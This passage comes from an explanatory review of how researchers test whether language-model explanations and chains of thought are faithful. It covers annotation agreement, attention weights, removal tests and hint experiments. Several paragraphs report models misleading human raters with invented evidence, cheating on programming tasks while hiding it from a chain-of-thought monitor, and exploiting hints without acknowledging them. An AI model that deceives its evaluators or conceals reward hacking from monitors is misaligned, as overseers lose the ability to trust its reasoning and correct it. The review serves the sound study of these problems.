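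Shen and colleagues report high final agreement, between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject. Their measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases the two annotators agree on, and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. When a third of the labels are "unfaithful", *p*ₑ is about 0.56, so agreement on 95% of cases gives κ = 0.39/0.44 = 0.89.

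Nothing in this formula refers to the model. Two people who both believed the sentence about debts would agree perfectly, and both would be wrong about the model that used postcodes. A high kappa shows that the annotators applied their guidelines in the same way. Labels probably need that consistency to be valid, but they may have it and still be wrong about the model's process. These figures also overstate consistency, because they measure agreement after the annotators had discussed their differences and dropped the unresolved cases.

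Shen and colleagues describe a model's internal reasoning as unobservable and offer visible signs of unfaithfulness as a practical substitute. They leave it to future work to test whether these signs match what happens inside the model. That comparison is needed to show whether the labels measure faithfulness, but the paper already calls them ground truth.

### What a reader can detect

The annotators' guidelines list eight types of signs. The most common are skipped steps (24% of the total) and reasoning that argues at length for the chosen option and neglects the others (20%). The rest include unexplained reversals, irrelevant justifications and unsupported confidence.

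Some flaws in an explanation are evidence about the process that produced the answer. One question describes a man, asks "His name is 'Bernie' what?" and offers "Bernie Sanders", "Bernie Madoff" and "Goetz" among its options. The model wrote that the answer must start with "Bernie" and then chose "Goetz". Its stated rule would have excluded that answer, so something else must have decided it. Similarly, if an explanation jumps from the facts of the question to the answer, it leaves out whatever process connected them.

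Other labels cannot be verified from the text. Asked to name an ethnic group where people love dancing, a model discussed four options in turn and picked one. The annotators called this unfaithful because it "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning". They may be right, but the model could have written the same sentences whether it had settled on its answer beforehand or really compared the options.

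A flaw may also be a matter of interpretation. In one chain of thought, the model derives the word "coma" from a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that it never stood for a phrase. The annotators labelled this unfaithful because the conclusion overturned the earlier steps without explanation, although a Greek root seems a good reason to think that a word is not an abbreviation. Even a clear contradiction is ambiguous evidence of unfaithfulness, since a model can reason inconsistently and report that reasoning accurately. The guidelines allow a faithful chain to contain logical errors, but they also list contradictions as a sign of unfaithfulness.

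Readers are better at finding faults in an explanation than at confirming that it is faithful. If they notice a gap, they know the explanation is incomplete, but one that reads smoothly may still be a rationalization. Readers also can't notice that a factor is missing if they have no reason to expect it. In their case studies, Wang and colleagues found internal features that had a large effect on the answer but corresponded to nothing in the chain of thought.

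The correctness of the answer may influence the labels too. The annotators judged 52% of the chains with wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 23% of those with right answers. This difference could arise because models rationalize more when they are wrong, or because readers find flaws more easily in reasoning that ends in a mistake.

### Detectors that agree with the experts

Shen and colleagues used the labels to assess eleven methods for detecting unfaithful reasoning. Two use a language model as the judge. Others are counterfactual tests, which alter the reasoning and count it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. The table gives the range of kappa across the four models, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

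| Detection method | Logic questions | Algebra questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the faithfulness of the whole chain | 0.30 to 0.59 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Model judges each step for errors | 0.17 to 0.34 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Add a mistake | 0.06 to 0.30 | 0.11 to 0.54 |
| Remove steps | −0.08 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.41 |
| Stop the reasoning early | −0.15 to 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.34 |
| Guess at random | −0.15 to 0.02 | −0.10 to 0.02 |

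Shen and colleagues conclude that language-model judges are the best detectors. The judge that rates whole chains clearly agrees most with the experts. It also does better than the judge that looks for errors, which suggests that the experts were not simply marking mistakes. But it is given the same text as the experts, and its instructions describe the same two kinds of unfaithfulness as their guidelines: post-hoc rationalization and reasoning with gaps or contradictions. This makes it more like a third annotator than an independent check. Its success shows that a model can reproduce the experts' labels, but not whether those labels are right about the process that produced the answer.

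The poor match between the labels and the counterfactual tests could mean that the labels are wrong about the process or that the tests are. For example, a model that can restore a deleted step by itself will keep its answer even if it normally uses that step, and the test will wrongly count the reasoning as unfaithful. The tests also agree only weakly with one another, so none of them can settle which labels are correct. But the poor match does show that labels and tests are not interchangeable, so a high score on FaithCoT-Bench does not establish that a detector can find reasoning that the answer does not depend on.

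The match is better for algebra, where adding a mistake reached 0.54 for one model. Shen and colleagues attribute this to how closely steps in mathematics depend on each other. If they are right, a visible gap in an algebraic solution is more likely to be a gap in what the model relied on, and reading may work better for algebra than for general knowledge questions.

The results also suggest that better models write more deceptively plausible reasoning. On questions about misconceptions, the whole-chain judge had an F1 of 76 (out of 100) on reasoning from Qwen2.5-7B, but only 53 on reasoning from GPT-4o-mini and 51 on reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence is mixed, because on the logic questions the judge's kappa was lowest for Gemini 2.5 Flash and highest for GPT-4o-mini.

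### Approval as a training reward

Developers commonly train language models on human approval. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and training adjusts the language model towards outputs that the second model scores higher. This score also depends only on the visible text, so training can raise it by changing what the model writes without changing how it reaches its answers.

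In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an output was correct. After training, the models convinced people more often but did not perform the tasks any better. The rate at which people accepted wrong outputs rose by 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs. The trained models had learned to back wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and they wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to run.

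Wen and colleagues could detect the problem because they had known answers to compare with people's verdicts. Someone who collects only ratings of explanations has no equivalent record of the model's process, and so cannot tell whether higher ratings mean the explanations became more faithful or just more convincing. Training on approval may also remove the contradictions and gaps that might help a reader notice an unfaithful explanation.

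*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model was trained to satisfy a reader of its reasoning, which was another language model. The model in training had been cheating on programming tasks, and its chain of thought often stated the plan openly. The researchers then penalized reasoning in which the reader detected cheating. With enough training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it, so its chain of thought became more acceptable to the reader and less faithful.

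## Testing highlighted words by removing them

Raters can't see how a model reached its output, but researchers can change the input or the model and observe whether the output changes. To test highlight explanations, they usually remove words from the input. If "boring" produced the label "negative", removing the word should make the model less confident in that label. The usefulness of this test depends on how the model combines words and on what the tester puts in place of the removed ones.

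### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that faithfulness tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out for debate without necessarily endorsing them.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. It is hard to dispute that models with the same reasoning should make the same predictions. If an explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, and its decisions differ from the large model's, it can't accurately describe the large model's reasoning. The reverse claim, that models with the same predictions must share their reasoning, is much more doubtful. It would let a tester reject any method that gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions. Lyu and colleagues object that different sorting algorithms all produce the same sorted list, and nobody would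 expect one explanation to fit them all. Similarly, the two loan models would agree on every applicant if everyone in the refused postcodes had high debts and nobody else did, but "Your debts are high for your income" would still be faithful only to model A.

Under the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A tester can therefore reject a method that explains two nearly identical cases differently. But Lyu and colleagues imagine two photographs of cats that differ only in fur length. A model might recognize one cat by its body and the other by its ears, so a faithful explanation would have to change. With text, it is also hard to say which inputs are similar, because replacing a word with a synonym may seem trivial to a person but substantially affect the model. Jacovi and Goldberg add that the assumption is more useful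 for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to reject a method, while a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs.

The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. A tester can then remove a few words and treat the change in the output as their contribution. The assumption fails when words depend on each other. If a review calls a film "boring and dull", either word may be enough for the label "negative". Removing them one at a time would then suggest that neither mattered.

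### The dispute over attention weights

The dispute over attention involved both the model assumption and the prediction assumption. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word before attention combines the results. They compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. One was the gradient, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's representation, and the other was how much the prediction changes when the word is left out. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, agreement between attention and gradients was about 0.37 for long film reviews and only about 0.1 for posts about baseball and hockey. For a simpler network that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

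Jain and Wallace then changed the weights directly. Keeping the rest of the network fixed, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the new ones emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the prediction by only 0.006. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible. Jacovi and Goldberg class this as a use of the prediction assumption, since it compares two conflicting explanations of one input while the output hardly changes. But when a model had identified diabetes from a hospital record, changing the weights did change its prediction, probably because a few words were decisive.

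Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so the model may never produce the weights that a researcher inserts by hand. They were also not surprised that other weights can lead to the same prediction. The film reviews average 179 words, so the network typically combines about 179 weighted items into one number, and many sets of weights will give the same result.

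Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the models needed attention by giving every word the same weight. On two news tasks, this barely lowered F1, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks because testing a model that does about as well without its attention weights can't show much about whether those weights explain its predictions.

For the remaining tasks, they trained a complete second model to imitate the first while attending to different words. Training minimized this quantity:

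difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention weights

A larger λ rewards the imitator more for using attention weights that differ from the original's. On film reviews, one imitator reached an F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, although their weights differed by 0.405 out of a maximum of about 0.69. Under the model assumption, this counts against attention as a faithful explanation, because the two models made nearly the same predictions with different weights. But the imitator may work differently from the original, in which case each set of weights could be faithful to its own model.

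Another experiment suggests that the two sets of weights were not interchangeable. Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simple model that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, the model scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a slightly more extreme imitator. The original weights therefore contain information about which words are useful for the task, which is some evidence that they are not arbitrary. However, weights can help a different model without describing how the first one reached its output.

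*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) proposes avoiding the dispute by using input saliency methods. The dispute's participants wanted to know how important each input word was to a prediction, and researchers had already designed these methods to measure that. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, still described the dispute as unlikely to end soon. Saliency methods need testing too, and most of the tests involve removing words.

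### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The best-known removal tests come from ERASER, the benchmark by DeYoung and colleagues that also supplies the human highlights described earlier. Let *x* be the input, *y* the label the model predicts for it, and *H* the highlighted words:

comprehensiveness = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *x* without *H*)

sufficiency = p(*y* | *x*) − p(*y* | *H* alone)

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability of the model's predicted label falls when the highlighted words are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, so a low score is good, despite the name. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident in that label. Neither uses the correct label, so both can assess explanations of wrong predictions.

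Suppose a model gives "The movie was boring but visually ok" a probability of 0.90 of being negative. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Highlight | Probability without it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| "movie" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Boring" does well on both measures and "movie" does badly on both. A word can also do well on one and badly on the other. In "The movie was boring and dull", highlighting only "boring" might give good sufficiency, because that word alone is enough for the label, but poor comprehensiveness, because "dull" remains when "boring" is removed. A low comprehensiveness score may therefore mean that the highlight is incomplete rather than that the highlighted word had no influence.

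A highlight of the whole text would get a perfect sufficiency score of 0, so testers have to control the highlight's length. DeYoung and colleagues either highlight as many words as people did on average, or average the scores for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They used the second approach to compare three methods with a random ranking of the words. One of the methods, LIME, runs the model on many altered versions of a text and fits a simple model to the results.

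| Method | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Film reviews: sufficiency | Sentence pairs: comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME has the best score in every column. Attention clearly beats the random ranking on film reviews, but on sentence pairs it is only slightly better than random on comprehensiveness and worse on sufficiency. On film reviews, attention also matches the human highlights best, with an AUPRC of 0.417 compared with 0.280 for LIME. The most plausible method there therefore does not score best on faithfulness.

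LIME's success is less impressive than it looks because LIME works in almost the same way as the test, by altering the text and recording what the model does. Lyu and colleagues regard this as the most basic problem with removal tests, because these tests make one way of explaining a model the standard for all the others.

DeYoung and colleagues did not apply the two measures to systems in which a selector passes highlighted words to a predictor, because they considered those highlights faithful by construction. The predictor's sufficiency score would be perfect even if the selector had already made the decision from words it did not pass on. In an example from Jacovi and Goldberg, the selector makes its decision from the word "Iran" in a film review and passes on only "disappointed".

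### The problem of unnatural text

Removing "boring" from the example leaves "The movie was but visually ok", which is ungrammatical. A model trained on complete sentences may become less confident because it has lost evidence or because the text is now so strange. Strange text may lower its confidence whichever words are deleted, so a highlight can get a good comprehensiveness score without identifying anything important. Removing pixels does less damage to an image, but Lyu and colleagues describe evidence of the same problem with images. When Hooker and colleagues (2019) retrained image classifiers on pictures with 90% of the input missing, the classifiers still achieved decent accuracy. Much of the drop in accuracy that earlier researchers had seen without retraining may therefore have come from the unfamiliar pictures rather than the loss of important pixels.

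Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) don't think this argument goes far enough. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, they argue that, for one trained model, removing the words clearly caused the prediction to change. They object that people expect a word's importance score to reflect what the model learned from its training data, but on inputs unlike any in that data, the output depends heavily on accidents of training, such as the random initial weights.

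They illustrate this with a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. The test replaces a word with a placeholder that stands for missing text and never appeared in training. Suppose two copies of the model start from different random weights and both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, but one gives the placeholder 0.20 and the other 0.80 (again, the numbers are invented). The comprehensiveness of a highlight on "awful" is then 0.75 for one copy and 0.15 for the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

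Hase and colleagues made the damaged texts familiar to the models by including them in training. They added a second copy of each training text that kept only 5% to 50% of its words, chosen at random, and gave it the same label. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. The models were much less affected by missing words, and the explanation scores changed drastically, which suggests that unfamiliar text had strongly affected the original scores.

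This remedy works only for someone who can train the model that way before using it. For a model already in use, the scores would apply to a retrained version, which may rely on different words. The retraining approach of Hooker and colleagues has the same drawback.

Hase and colleagues also compared explanation methods with random search, which tries random highlights and keeps the one with the best score. Given equal computing time, neither LIME nor any other established method consistently beat random search, and only a search procedure that Hase and colleagues developed did. A tester can therefore get good sufficiency scores by searching for highlights that score well, so such scores are weak evidence that a method shows how the model works.

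### Random words as a baseline

Basu and Chakraborty leave the model unchanged and try to account for the strange text that removing words produces. Their method, ICE, compares each highlight with 50 random sets of words. Keeping only a random set also produces strange text, so a highlight gets credit only if it preserves the prediction better than most of the random sets do.

ICE first calculates what share of the model's original signal survives when only the highlighted words *H* are kept. If *s* is the model's score for its predicted label, the normalized score retention is:

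retention = (*s*(*H* kept) − *s*(empty text)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty text))

A value of 1 means that the highlighted words preserve the whole signal, and 0 means that they do no better than an empty text. Basu and Chakraborty handle the gaps left by removed words in two ways. Deletion closes the gaps, while replacement fills them with words from other texts in the same collection, except words that strongly suggest a label.

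In a film-review example, the model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive".

| | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Text the model receives | "gorgeous seductive" | "gorgeous a seductive an" |
| Score | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Retention | 0.22/0.28 = 0.79 | 0.11/0.28 = 0.39 |
| Random sets beaten | 92% | 68% |

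The same two words preserve most of the signal under deletion but less than half under replacement. Basu and Chakraborty call the highlight "faithful" in one case and "weakly faithful" in the other, although their scale puts anything above 60% in the higher category.

They also give a formula for the probability that a random highlight would do as well:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (number of random sets + 1)

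Beating 92% of the 50 random sets means that four did at least as well, so *p* = 5/51 = 0.098. For replacement, *p* = 17/51 = 0.33. Neither is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so one short sentence is weak evidence. The main results are more reliable because they average the share of random sets beaten (the win rate) over about 500 texts.

### How much the method of removal matters

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven fairly small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four collections of English texts. They highlighted the 20% of words that ranked highest by attention or by gradients. The largest difference between deletion and replacement was for Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, where the win rate for attention was 86.4% under deletion but 42.6% under replacement. The rate for gradients was nearly the same under both (83.7% and 83.4%). A researcher who used only deletion would conclude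 that attention was slightly better than gradients and miss that it did worse than random under replacement.

Most gaps were much smaller, with a median gap of 1.7 points on short texts. Five of the 28 comparisons for attention crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion tended to give higher rates on short texts, while replacement tended to give higher rates on long film reviews. For Llama 3.2, the rate on long reviews rose from 71.3% under deletion to 91.8% under replacement, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a long review badly damages it.

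Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both methods and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. For Qwen 2.5 on sentence pairs, for example, the rates were 77.3% and 77.5%. Agreement would be stronger evidence if replacement produced natural text, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more like a real review than "gorgeous seductive", even though it has almost the right number of words. The two methods could agree because the model reacts similarly to both kinds of nonsense.

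In 18 of the 56 settings that used deletion, highlights did worse than random words on average. By the published win rates, 14 of these used gradients, which often gave the highest scores to function words at the start of a sentence and low scores to the words that carried its meaning. The lowest rate was 29.5%, for GPT-2 on sentence pairs. Nine of the 18 rates were between 45% and 50%, and Basu and Chakraborty report margins of error of about 2 to 6 points for other settings. The highlights in some of those nine settings may therefore be no worse than random words, but they would still be useless as explanations.

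The wording of the instruction also affected the results. Across five versions of the same request to classify short film reviews, the win rate for GPT-2's attention ranged from 43.4% to 72.7%. A different instruction may lead the model to rely on different words in the review, so the test is not necessarily at fault. But a single figure for "GPT-2 on film reviews" describes only one version of the task.

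### Scores with and without a baseline

DeYoung and colleagues had already published random scores, averaged over ten runs, alongside their results, but they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance. Basu and Chakraborty compared ICE with ERASER-style scores on steps in a chain of thought, rather than highlighted words, in 120 settings covering ten models, six tasks and two measures. They counted an ERASER-style score above 0.5 or an ICE win rate above 55% as a positive result.

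The two approaches disagreed in 53 settings (44%), and in 49 of those the ERASER-style score was positive while ICE's was not. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, comprehensiveness was high, at 0.86, but removing the tested steps affected the output more than removing random ones in only 20% of cases. Removing almost any steps had a large effect, so the high score did not show that the tested steps were especially important.

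The 44% figure depends partly on the 0.5 cut-off that Basu and Chakraborty chose for the comparison. DeYoung and colleagues set no cut-off and offered their random scores for reference. A reader who compared the 0.86 with the score for random steps would probably have reached the same conclusion as one who used ICE.

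## Testing written explanations by changing the question

Removal tests need a list of words to remove, which written explanations rarely supply because they paraphrase the input and often add facts from outside it. Researchers usually test written explanations by changing the question instead, according to *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023). They add something to the question, record whether the model's answer changes, and then check whether the new explanation mentions the addition. The postcode test for the two loan models is similar. If changing only the postcode changes the decision, a letter that attributes the decision to the applicant's debts has left out the deciding factor.

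### Biased prompts

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this logic to chains of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and biased the prompts in two ways that had no bearing on which answer was right. In one version, they placed several solved examples before the question and arranged the examples' options so that the correct one was always (A). In the other, the user suggested an answer.

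When the bias favoured a wrong option, accuracy on 13 tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Turpin and colleagues read 426 explanations that supported the biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias. The rest gave reasons why the answer was correct, so a reader would have seen no sign of why the model had switched. The researchers could see the switch only because they also had the model's answer to the unbiased question.

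### Inserted words

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) used smaller changes. In one example from e-SNLI, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra, and the second reads "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the second sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is reasonable because the man's suit is black. But its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", fails the test because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

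One program inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs, while a second model learned to propose insertions that would change the answer. For 67.3% of the e-SNLI questions, at least one insertion changed the answer given by one version of the tested model. In 55.0% of those cases, the explanation omitted the inserted text, which gives a failure rate of 37.0% across all questions. The highest failure rates on two collections of common-sense questions were 59.0% (CoS-E) and 51.9% (ComVE).

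These figures depend partly on how many insertions the researchers tried. Each source supplied up to 16 per question, and Atanasova and colleagues note that more attempts might have found more failures. They also warn that the test does not measure overall faithfulness, because it covers only explanations of answers that an insertion has changed. An insertion may also change the answer indirectly, by making the model rely on some other word. Atanasova and colleagues think the explanation should still mention the insertion in that case, since adding it changed the answer.

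### Mentions of words that made no difference

An explanation that copied out the whole question would always contain the inserted word, so it would never fail this test. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) point out this loophole and argue that a useful explanation must also leave out what did not matter. They therefore include the insertions that had little or no effect and calculate the correlation between how much each insertion influenced the model and whether the explanation mentioned it.

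The simplest version of the correlation, phi, needs only four counts. Suppose a tester makes 100 insertions with these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Did not change the answer | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The original test uses only the first row and gives a mention rate of 12/20, or 60%. Phi uses both rows. It multiplies the two counts where mention and influence agree, subtracts the product of the two where they disagree, and divides by the square root of the product of the four totals:

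φ = (12 × 64 − 8 × 16) / √(20 × 80 × 28 × 72) = 640 / 1,796 ≈ 0.36

A score of 1 would mean that the explanations mentioned every insertion that changed the answer and no others. A score of 0 would mean that a mention carried no information about whether the insertion changed the answer.

If the model mentions 90% of all insertions, whatever their effect, the counts are 18 and 2 in the first row and 72 and 8 in the second, so the numerator is 18 × 8 − 2 × 72 = 0. The original test would still give this model a score of 90%. If the model mentioned every insertion, the numerator and denominator would both be zero, which leaves phi undefined, but researchers treat this case as no correlation. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, a model whose mentions are unrelated to influence can get a perfect score on the original test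 but cannot have an expected phi above zero.

The 2024 paper used a finer measure of influence than a change of answer. If an insertion moves an option from 49% to 51%, the answer may change although the model has hardly moved, while a shift from 1% to 49% may leave the answer as it was. Siegel and colleagues therefore measured the total shift in probability. With *P* and *Q* as the model's probabilities before and after the insertion, the shift is:

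shift = ½ × Σ |*P*(answer) − *Q*(answer)|

The sum covers all possible answers, and the result ranges from 0 to 1. For example, inserting "joyous" before "horses" produced a shift of 0.7 when the question was whether the horses were scrawny.

The results for Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023 that here gave its answer before its explanation, show how far the two tests can diverge:

| Questions | Omitted the word, when it changed the answer | Correlation of mention with shift |
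|---|---|---|
| ECQA (common sense, five options) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ComVE (which sentence is absurd) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations have the lowest correlation because they are long, repeat much of the question and mention most insertions, whether or not those insertions mattered. Yet they look the most faithful when only omissions are counted. The loophole therefore affects real explanations, even when nobody is trying to exploit it.

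### What else affects the correlation

The later paper by Siegel and colleagues found that phi accounts for 92% of the variation in the finer measure across models and settings, so testers can usually manage without probabilities, which companies often do not disclose. It also identified a weakness in both measures. If *a* is the mention rate for insertions that changed the answer, *b* the rate for the others, and *k* the number of the first divided by the number of the second, then:

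φ = √*k* × (*a* − *b*) / √[(*ak* + *b*) × ((1 − *a*)*k* + 1 − *b*)]

In the example, *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.2 and *k* is 20/80. If half of the insertions changed the answer, the same mention rates would give a phi of 0.41. If only 1.4% did, as happened with one large model on ComVE, phi would be 0.12. The explanations would be equally selective in all three cases, so testers shouldn't compare phi scores from sets with very different proportions of influential insertions.

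When influential insertions are rare, phi also favours short explanations, because mentioning a harmless word lowers the score more than omitting an influential one. Siegel and colleagues propose a second score that avoids both problems. They ask a model for explanations of several lengths, plot *a* against *b* for each, and measure the area under the outline of the points. An area of 0.5 means mentions carry no information, and 1 is perfect. A single point at *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.2 gives an area of 0.7, however many insertions changed the answer.

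Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger models scored higher on faithfulness than smaller ones from the same family. Models that answered more questions correctly also tended to score higher. But the questions required only common sense, and Siegel and colleagues caution that such questions probably give an accurate model no incentive to produce a plausible explanation instead of a faithful one. The trend may not hold when people would object to the real reason for a model's answer.

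*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to pictures by editing out one object, such as a backpack. In its version of the simple test, a failure occurs only when the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the missing object, and the score is the percentage of all pictures without a failure. If 5 answers in 100 change and no explanation mentions the missing object, the score is still 95%. For this reason, the eight models often scored close to the maximum. The correlation was more informative and was generally higher for explanations written after the answer than for chains of thought.

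### Hints given to reasoning models

Reasoning models can fail to mention hints that change their answers, even though developers train them to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a study from Anthropic, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains that omitted the hint tended to be longer than the others, so brevity did not cause the omissions. When further training led a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them in fewer than 2% of cases.

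Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, most of them from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The five hints that were sentences or tags added to the question produced 10,276 switches. Young then had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. A second procedure searched for telltale phrases and sent only the chains that had none to a panel of three other models.

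| What the hint claims | Acknowledged, by the Sonnet judge | Acknowledged, by the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |
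| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Acknowledgement rates, as measured by the Sonnet judge, ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In the two families with both an older and a newer model in the study, the newer model scored higher. Model size explained almost none of the variation across the 12 models. This does not contradict the trend that Siegel and colleagues found, because theirs held within families.

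Young concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than rule-breaking. That conclusion depends on the judge, because in the phrase search, models acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. If a chain mentions the professor and then argues for the answer on other grounds, it would pass the phrase search, but the Sonnet judge could find that the chain did not rely on the hint. The choice of judge also affects how models rank against each other. Qwen3.5-27B comes first by one count (98.9%) and seventh by the other (68.3%).

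Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint. The sixth hint contained no text and only moved the target answer to position (A). It produced 186 switches in about 6,000 attempts, a rough estimate of how often a small disturbance leads a model to that option. The claim about a previous answer produced only 650 switches. If 186 of those were unrelated to the hint, the acknowledgement rate among the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

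Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, which scored 74.8% in Young's, almost twice the earlier 39%. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a wider range of acknowledgements. A faithfulness score therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

The results also depend on which text counts as the explanation. A cruder keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but a short answer to a multiple-choice question may omit nearly all the reasoning, including the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer usually won't learn that a hint influenced it.

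### Omission and misstatement

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe part of what the model did, as the sentence about debts does for loan model C.

Their first evidence comes from other faithfulness tests. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and either replaced the reasoning with three dots or trained individual steps out of the model. They counted a chain as faithful if the answer then changed. For some models, more than half of the chains passed one of these tests, although the results varied widely between models and hints.

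These tests measure something different, however. Siegel and colleagues distinguish explanatory faithfulness (whether an explanation reflects how the model decided) from causal faithfulness (whether the answer depends on the reasoning text). A chain of thought can be causally faithful without being explanatorily faithful. For example, a hint might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for option D, which then leads it to choose D. The answer depends on the argument, but a reader won't learn why the model argued for D.

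The second piece of evidence comes from repeated sampling. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 chains per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and estimated the probability that at least one chain in a random selection of *k* would mention the hint. If *n* chains remain and *c* of them mention it, the probability is:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* chains from *n*. With the professor's opinion, the figure reached almost 0.9 at *k* = 16 for the small model Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 0.5 for two Llama models. With an answer in the metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option, the figure barely rose for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the professor's opinion was often missing only because a single chain had no room for it, and they consider the steady rise incompatible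 with models mentioning it at random.

The formula doesn't support that inference. The chance of finding at least one mention rises with *k* whenever any chain contains one. If a model mentioned the hint at random in 10% of its chains, the figure at *k* = 16 would be about 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81. If it did so in 0.1% of them, the figure would be under 0.02 and the curve would look flat. Different base rates could therefore produce both patterns they observed. Their automatic judge is also unreliable, because only 36% of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint really did so, and one false alarm in 16 chains is enough to count as a success. In any case, a user normally sees only one chain.

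For the third piece of evidence, Zaman and Srivastava combined questions and chains from different runs. Let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = *p*(question with hint, original chain) − *p*(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = *p*(original question, chain written after the hint) − *p*(original question, original chain)

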